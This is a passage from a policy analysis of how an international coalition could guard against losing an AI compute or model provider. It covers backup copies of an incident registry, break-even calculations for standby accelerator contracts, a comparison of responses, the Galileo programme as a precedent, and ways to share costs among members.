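| | Weekly copies, only C takes reports | Daily copies, every member takes reports |
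|---|---|---|
| Existing entries lost | 70 | 10 |
| Of these, confidential | 28 | 4 |
| Confidential reports with nowhere to go during the eight weeks | 224 | 0 |

Developers may be able to resend some of the lost reports, but only if they have kept them. Preventing the loss would cost very little, and even rebuilding the list of incidents is cheap compared with compute. The list needs no accelerators, and four people working for eight weeks would cost about €62,000 at the €100,000 a year per person assumed earlier.

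The members would still have to choose the new host carefully. B is the obvious candidate, unless the government that stopped A also has power over B. Because the registry is small, a member state could run it on its own computers while a second member keeps a copy ready. Several members should share the cost from the start, so that no single budget decision ends the service.

Copies can't replace the reports that a departing provider stops sending. If A also develops AI models and sends one of the four confidential reports each day, its departure would remove 56 reports over the eight weeks and seven a week after that. A's contract with the coalition could require it to keep reporting for a year after the service ends. A court might enforce that requirement if A left for business reasons, but probably not if A's own government had ordered it to stop.

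## When a dependency is worth removing

Daily copies of a small registry cost so little that a coalition can keep them without much debate. It is harder to decide whether to keep thousands of accelerators in reserve, because members pay for them every year and may never need them.

### The argument for rebuilding in advance

The case for building a replacement before a provider withdraws rests on five premises:

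1. The provider may withdraw.
2. The loss would cost more than protection against it.
3. The coalition can build the replacement in time for it to be useful.
4. The replacement would be less exposed to withdrawal than the service it replaces.
5. The coalition has no better use for the money.

The argument needs all five, so it can succeed for one function and fail for another.

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and the White House's request in September that developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute show that withdrawal is a real possibility, though not how likely it is. A sceptic could call the suspension an aberration, since access came back within weeks and American companies have good reason to lobby against a repeat. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it, and that an executive order that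 June created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. The September request supports their argument.

The loss could be small if slightly older technology would do the job. Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether AI's abilities in cyber attack and defence will level off, so that a country could trail the leaders without much harm. They advise against planning on it, because the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as its counterpart 18 months earlier. Their argument applies well to a coalition that defends networks against attackers using new models, but much less to one that uses its shared machines to translate documents.

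Large projects may also arrive too late. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, describes Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that develops models for robots and industry. Noetra plans one main model for around fiscal year 2028 and another for around 2030, so it would be little help to anyone who lost a provider in 2027. Brookings treats such timetables as a reason to start now. A coalition can also begin with the quickest steps, copying data and model weights this month and signing a standby contract this year, long before a new data centre could open.

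Noetra is also a replacement that remains exposed, because it will train on about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs and will still need American permission for its next order. Open-weight models have a similar weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Such restrictions could leave an allied country's main supplier and its backup both subject to the American government.

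In *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper for the Portulans Institute, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) accept that pooled computing would not end dependence on the United States and China. They claim only that it would make the dependence reversible, since a coalition with some machines of its own could withstand being cut off and negotiate to restore access. This argument is sound if it is about having time to negotiate, because the coalition's machines would keep running after a ban on new chips.

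Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with few resources would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on basic cyber security than by training its own models. This is a strong objection to a frontier training programme but a weaker one to a small reserve. They estimate, for example, that a country could test models independently and train the necessary staff for tens of millions of dollars a year.

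### The break-even chance

Suppose a fourth company offers to hold 15,000 accelerators ready for the invented coalition. It may rent them to other customers in the meantime, but must free them at once if provider A withdraws. It charges €500 a month for each, or €90 million a year. If the contract would avoid a loss of €1.5 billion, it pays for itself on average when:

yearly chance of withdrawal × €1.5 billion > €90 million

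Dividing €90 million by €1.5 billion gives a break-even chance of 6% a year. At that rate, A would withdraw about once every 17 years on average, and the chance of at least one withdrawal within ten years would be 46%.

The result depends just as much on the size of the loss. In the earlier example, A's withdrawal cost the coalition 240,000 accelerator-months during a 16-month gap. A loss of €1.5 billion values each of these at €6,250, and other values give very different thresholds:

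| Value of a lost accelerator-month | Loss avoided | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000, as in the earlier example | €240 million | 37.5% |
| €6,250 | €1.5 billion | 6% |
| €11,000, close to Jensen Huang's estimate of commercial revenue | €2.64 billion | 3.4% |

A coalition that does public research would therefore sign only if it were very worried about A, while one that sells AI services might sign as a routine precaution.

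Buying 15,000 accelerators at 2026 prices would cost about €400 million a year over six years, which would raise the threshold from 6% to 27%. Members could reduce the net cost by using the machines until the reserve was needed. But the machines would no longer be a reserve if members came to rely on them for essential work.

The contract may also fail when the coalition needs it. Suppose a third of possible withdrawals would result from a government order that also bound the standby company. The contract would then avoid an average of only €1 billion per withdrawal, and the threshold would rise to 9%. If every likely order covered both companies, the contract would have no value.

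A coalition may reasonably pay more than the break-even calculation suggests if the loss would force it to close. People insure their houses for the same reason, although the average customer pays more in premiums than they get back in claims.

### Why the chance is hard to estimate

A provider's good record is weak evidence that it won't withdraw in the future. If the true chance of withdrawal were 6% a year, A would still have a 54% chance of going ten years without withdrawing. Even at 20% a year, it would have an 11% chance. To rule out a 6% annual chance with 95% confidence, an analyst would need 49 years of uninterrupted supply, and the chance would have to stay the same throughout, even though governments and laws change much faster than that.

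An analyst can sometimes decide without a precise estimate. If well-informed people put the chance anywhere between 1% and 20%, a measure that breaks even at 0.5% is worth buying and one that breaks even at 37.5% isn't. For measures that break even at 3.4% or 6%, which are inside that range, the members have to use their judgement.

The coalition's own actions may also change the chance. According to Brookings, Washington would probably react to a joint AI effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea, perhaps with new licence conditions on chips or tighter rules in cloud contracts. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The draft said members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be China's new AI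 cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

Such a reaction could make a bad investment look like a good one. Suppose the chance of withdrawal is 4% a year but would rise to 8% if the coalition signed its standby contract. Once signed, the contract would seem worthwhile, because 8% is above the 6% threshold. Without it, the coalition's expected loss would have been 4% of €1.5 billion, or €60 million a year, less than the €90 million fee. The members should therefore base their decision on the chance of withdrawal without the contract. If the standby took two years to prepare, they would also face the higher risk without protection during that time.

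A reserve could instead make withdrawal less likely, because threatening to cut off supply works less well against a coalition that can manage without that supply. This applies only when the government wants to coerce the coalition. The American officials who restricted Fable 5 wanted to keep it from foreign military intelligence, and a European reserve of accelerators would have given them no reason to leave it unrestricted. A quiet contract with a cloud company is also less likely to provoke a reaction than a public plan to rival American AI.

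### Comparing the responses

A coalition can choose among at least seven responses, and each one covers different forms of withdrawal:

| Response | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | A cut-off, worse service, new conditions or a commercial exit | Refusal of the newest closed models; a lasting ban on chips and spare parts |
| A second supplier | The same decisions, if only one supplier makes them | An order that binds both suppliers |
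| A small reserve for essential work | The same decisions as full duplication, for essential work only | Other work; refusal of the newest closed models |
| Open-weight models | Loss of a closed model, or new conditions on its use | Loss of compute; refusal of access before release |
| Contractual guarantees | A commercial exit, worse service or new conditions | A legal order |
| Mutual dependence through chipmaking equipment | Coercion by a government that needs the equipment | A commercial exit; an urgent security order |
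| Accepted risk | Nothing | Every form |

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, as well as an open-weight model, and to practise switching between them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the United States similarly told its national-security agencies to draw on diverse suppliers. For most countries, though, the only frontier developers outside American control are Chinese. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all three sides suspicious.

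An open-weight model is a cheap backup for a coalition that already has computers. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators. These would cost about $12 million at Bernstein's price, and the hypothetical coalition would still have 40,000 accelerators after A left. A coalition that rented all its compute from A would have the weights but no computers to run them on.

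Notice periods can be even better value. Six months' notice from A would save the invented coalition 90,000 accelerator-months, worth about €560 million at €6,250 each. In return, the coalition might spend a few weeks negotiating and pay a slightly higher price. A could not honour the clause if its government ordered it to stop at once. For that case, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Chatham House suggests that countries also set money aside and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance.

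These measures overlap, so their combined benefit is less than the sum of their separate benefits. Once the coalition has a notice clause that A would honour, the remaining loss is about €940 million, so the €90 million standby contract breaks even at 9.6% instead of 6%. It therefore makes sense to take the cheap measures first and then recalculate whether the expensive ones are still worthwhile.

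Only a few coalitions have the option of mutual dependence. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea leads in the fast memory that accelerators need. Chatham House proposes that countries trade such strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the countries want to avoid. US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with US technology, so the Dutch government doesn't fully control this source of leverage. A halt in equipment sales would also take effect slowly, while a government can stop access to a model within hours.

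Accepting the risk is often the right decision. The invented coalition could lose B and still meet its essential need for compute, so it has no reason to pay to replace B's machines. It should record why it accepted the risk, because the decision would be wrong if A had already left or the essential need had grown.

### Joint development, specialisation and trust

Brookings argues for developing AI jointly. Under its plan, countries would pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.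 The plan makes most sense for countries that fear falling behind for decades, and a coalition that only wants to keep its present services running needs far less.

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that each member of a coalition specialise in what it already does well. They rated seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven measures of AI governance. The European Union led on five of the seven governance measures but was weak on nine of the eleven production layers, while Taiwan led in chip manufacturing and scored at the bottom on governance. A coalition could combine these strengths, as Airbus did with French airframes, British wings, German fuselage sections and Spanish tails. It would also hold a modest shared pool of computing, which they compare to a spare wheel.

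Specialisation avoids paying for the same thing several times, but it also removes backups. If only one member makes chips and only one tests models, each becomes a single point of failure. García-Herrero and Dutta don't specify how large the "spare wheel", or backup capacity, should be. The coalition can size it to its essential need, which in the example is 15,000 accelerators if A is the provider most likely to leave.

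Singh and Sengupta argue for managed interdependence, in which a country controls some parts of its AI and accepts foreign supply for the rest. Their model gives two rules. A country should divide its budget so that the last euro spent on data, compute, models or norms adds the same amount of sovereignty. It should also choose a level of openness O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks, at which one more step would add as much risk as benefit:

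(1 − α) × gk ÷ (1 + kO) = λp

Here α is the weight the country gives to sovereignty, g and k determine the benefits of openness, p is the risk that each step adds, and λ is how much the country minds that risk. With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 9 and λp = 1, the best level of openness is about 0.39. If the country minds the risk twice as much, the best level falls to about 0.14.

The model makes the trade-off clear, but nobody can measure most of its quantities. It also leaves out the main reason for holding a reserve, which is to reduce the harm from exposure to foreign suppliers. In the model, spending on a country's own compute raises its sovereignty score but does not reduce that harm.

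*Cloudbusting*, a report from the Atlantic Council in Washington, objects to rules about where cloud computing takes place. It recommends that governments start with criteria that verifiably make customers' operations more secure. The objection is a good one, since an American company could still close its data centre in Germany. But a cloud service that is secure against attackers can still stop when its provider receives a legal order. A coalition could adopt the Atlantic Council's approach if it added criteria for who can order the service to stop and how long it would keep running after such an order.

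### Galileo as a test case

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although an ally, the United States, already provided GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to the possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS in a crisis. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), Europe wanted an independent capability and the most sophisticated technology available, and expected the system to be commercially viable. Only part of Galileo's cost therefore paid for protection against losing GPS.

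The plan of November 2000 was badly wrong about money and time:

| | Plan in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up to full deployment | €3.33 billion | €5.58 billion, by the 2007 estimate |
| Public share of that cost | €1.8 billion | All of it |
| Start of services | 2008 | 2016 |
| Full operational capability | 2008 | Reached by January 2026 |

Private investors were supposed to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deployment, but negotiations with them stalled in early 2007 and the public budget took over. The expected public cost had roughly tripled. Governments caused some of the delay. In the second half of 2005, disputes over which companies would take part and which countries would host the ground facilities blocked both the negotiations and the technical work. The auditors also found that the programme had lacked a strong manager.

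Galileo has provided services since 2016, according to Inside GNSS's *European Space Community Aiming High in 2026* (2026). NEREUS's *Key Messages from the Opening Address of Commissioner Andrius Kubilius* (2026) reports the commissioner as saying that the system has reached full operational capability. But in mid-2026 EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, was still working on initial operational capability for Galileo's restricted service, which is for emergency services, security forces and the military. These users would probably need Galileo most if the United States denied them GPS.

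Europe did gain a system that it owns and that more than 4 billion people use, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Successful Launch of Galileo L14 Strengthens European Union's Satellite Navigation Capabilities*. Inside GNSS reports that in July 2025 Galileo became the first civilian system of its kind to authenticate its navigation data cryptographically, which helps receivers detect forged signals. These gains are hard to value. A later audit, summarised in European Sources Online's *EU space programmes Galileo and Copernicus* (2021), found that the EU had no framework for reliably assessing the benefits.

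The auditors' report gives an early estimate of €220 million a year for running Galileo and replacing its satellites. Spreading the €5.58 billion over 20 years adds about €280 million, for a total of roughly €500 million a year. If losing GPS would cost Europe €50 billion, a figure invented for illustration, Galileo would break even on protection alone at a 1% yearly chance of denial. But Galileo could offer no protection until it worked, and its first services came eight years later than planned.

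The wait for Galileo did limited damage because Europeans could keep using GPS. A coalition that started building only after its provider had left would have nothing to use in the meantime. Galileo is therefore evidence for starting early and for expecting the public to pay more than first budgeted.

### Who pays and who controls the replacement

Suppose the invented coalition has three members, which would lose €900 million, €450 million and €150 million if A withdrew. They put the chance at 8% a year, so the €90 million standby contract is worth buying. They still have to divide the fee:

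| Member | Expected yearly benefit | Equal share of the fee | Share in proportion to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €72 million | €30 million | €54 million |
| Medium | €36 million | €30 million | €27 million |
| Small | €12 million | €30 million | €9 million |
| Total | €120 million | €90 million | €90 million |

If members split the fee equally, the small member pays more than twice what it can expect to gain and would do better to leave. Splitting the fee in proportion to what each member would lose leaves every member better off, but gives each a reason to understate its loss. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, whether in money, technology, energy or data. A member that understated its loss to lower its fee would then get fewer machines in a crisis. But a poor member with an urgent need would also get fewer, so the coalition may want to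 guarantee everyone a minimum.

The arrangement also has to survive a member's departure. If the large member left, the other two would expect to gain €48 million a year, too little to cover the €90 million contract. They could still afford a smaller contract, which would cost €36 million at the same unit price. A half-built data centre would be much harder to shrink. García-Herrero and Dutta note that a member might also build enough capacity for itself and then stop sharing it, but they do not offer a solution. Brookings proposes making access to shared computing and to other members' public contracts depend on continued contributions.

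A shared replacement can also recreate the original dependency. If the coalition replaced A with one joint centre of 60,000 accelerators, losing that centre would cause the same shortfall as losing A. The host country could restrict access during a dispute or take over the machines in an emergency. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore want members to agree on data, audits, benefits and how to settle disputes before they build anything. Such an agreement would help in ordinary disputes, but a host government could break it if the stakes were high enough.

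Three centres of 20,000 accelerators in different countries would give better protection, because the coalition would still have 80,000 accelerators after losing one centre. Each centre would need its own operator and sign-in service. The coalition would need more staff and would find large training runs harder, and all three centres might still depend on the same American chips.

Dividing control too widely can leave no one responsible for delivering a product. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding customer orders and a company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the large American cloud companies. A coalition could have one body buy and install the machines, then hand each centre to a separate operator. Large decisions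 would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them. If the buying body later lost its funding, the installed machines would keep running.
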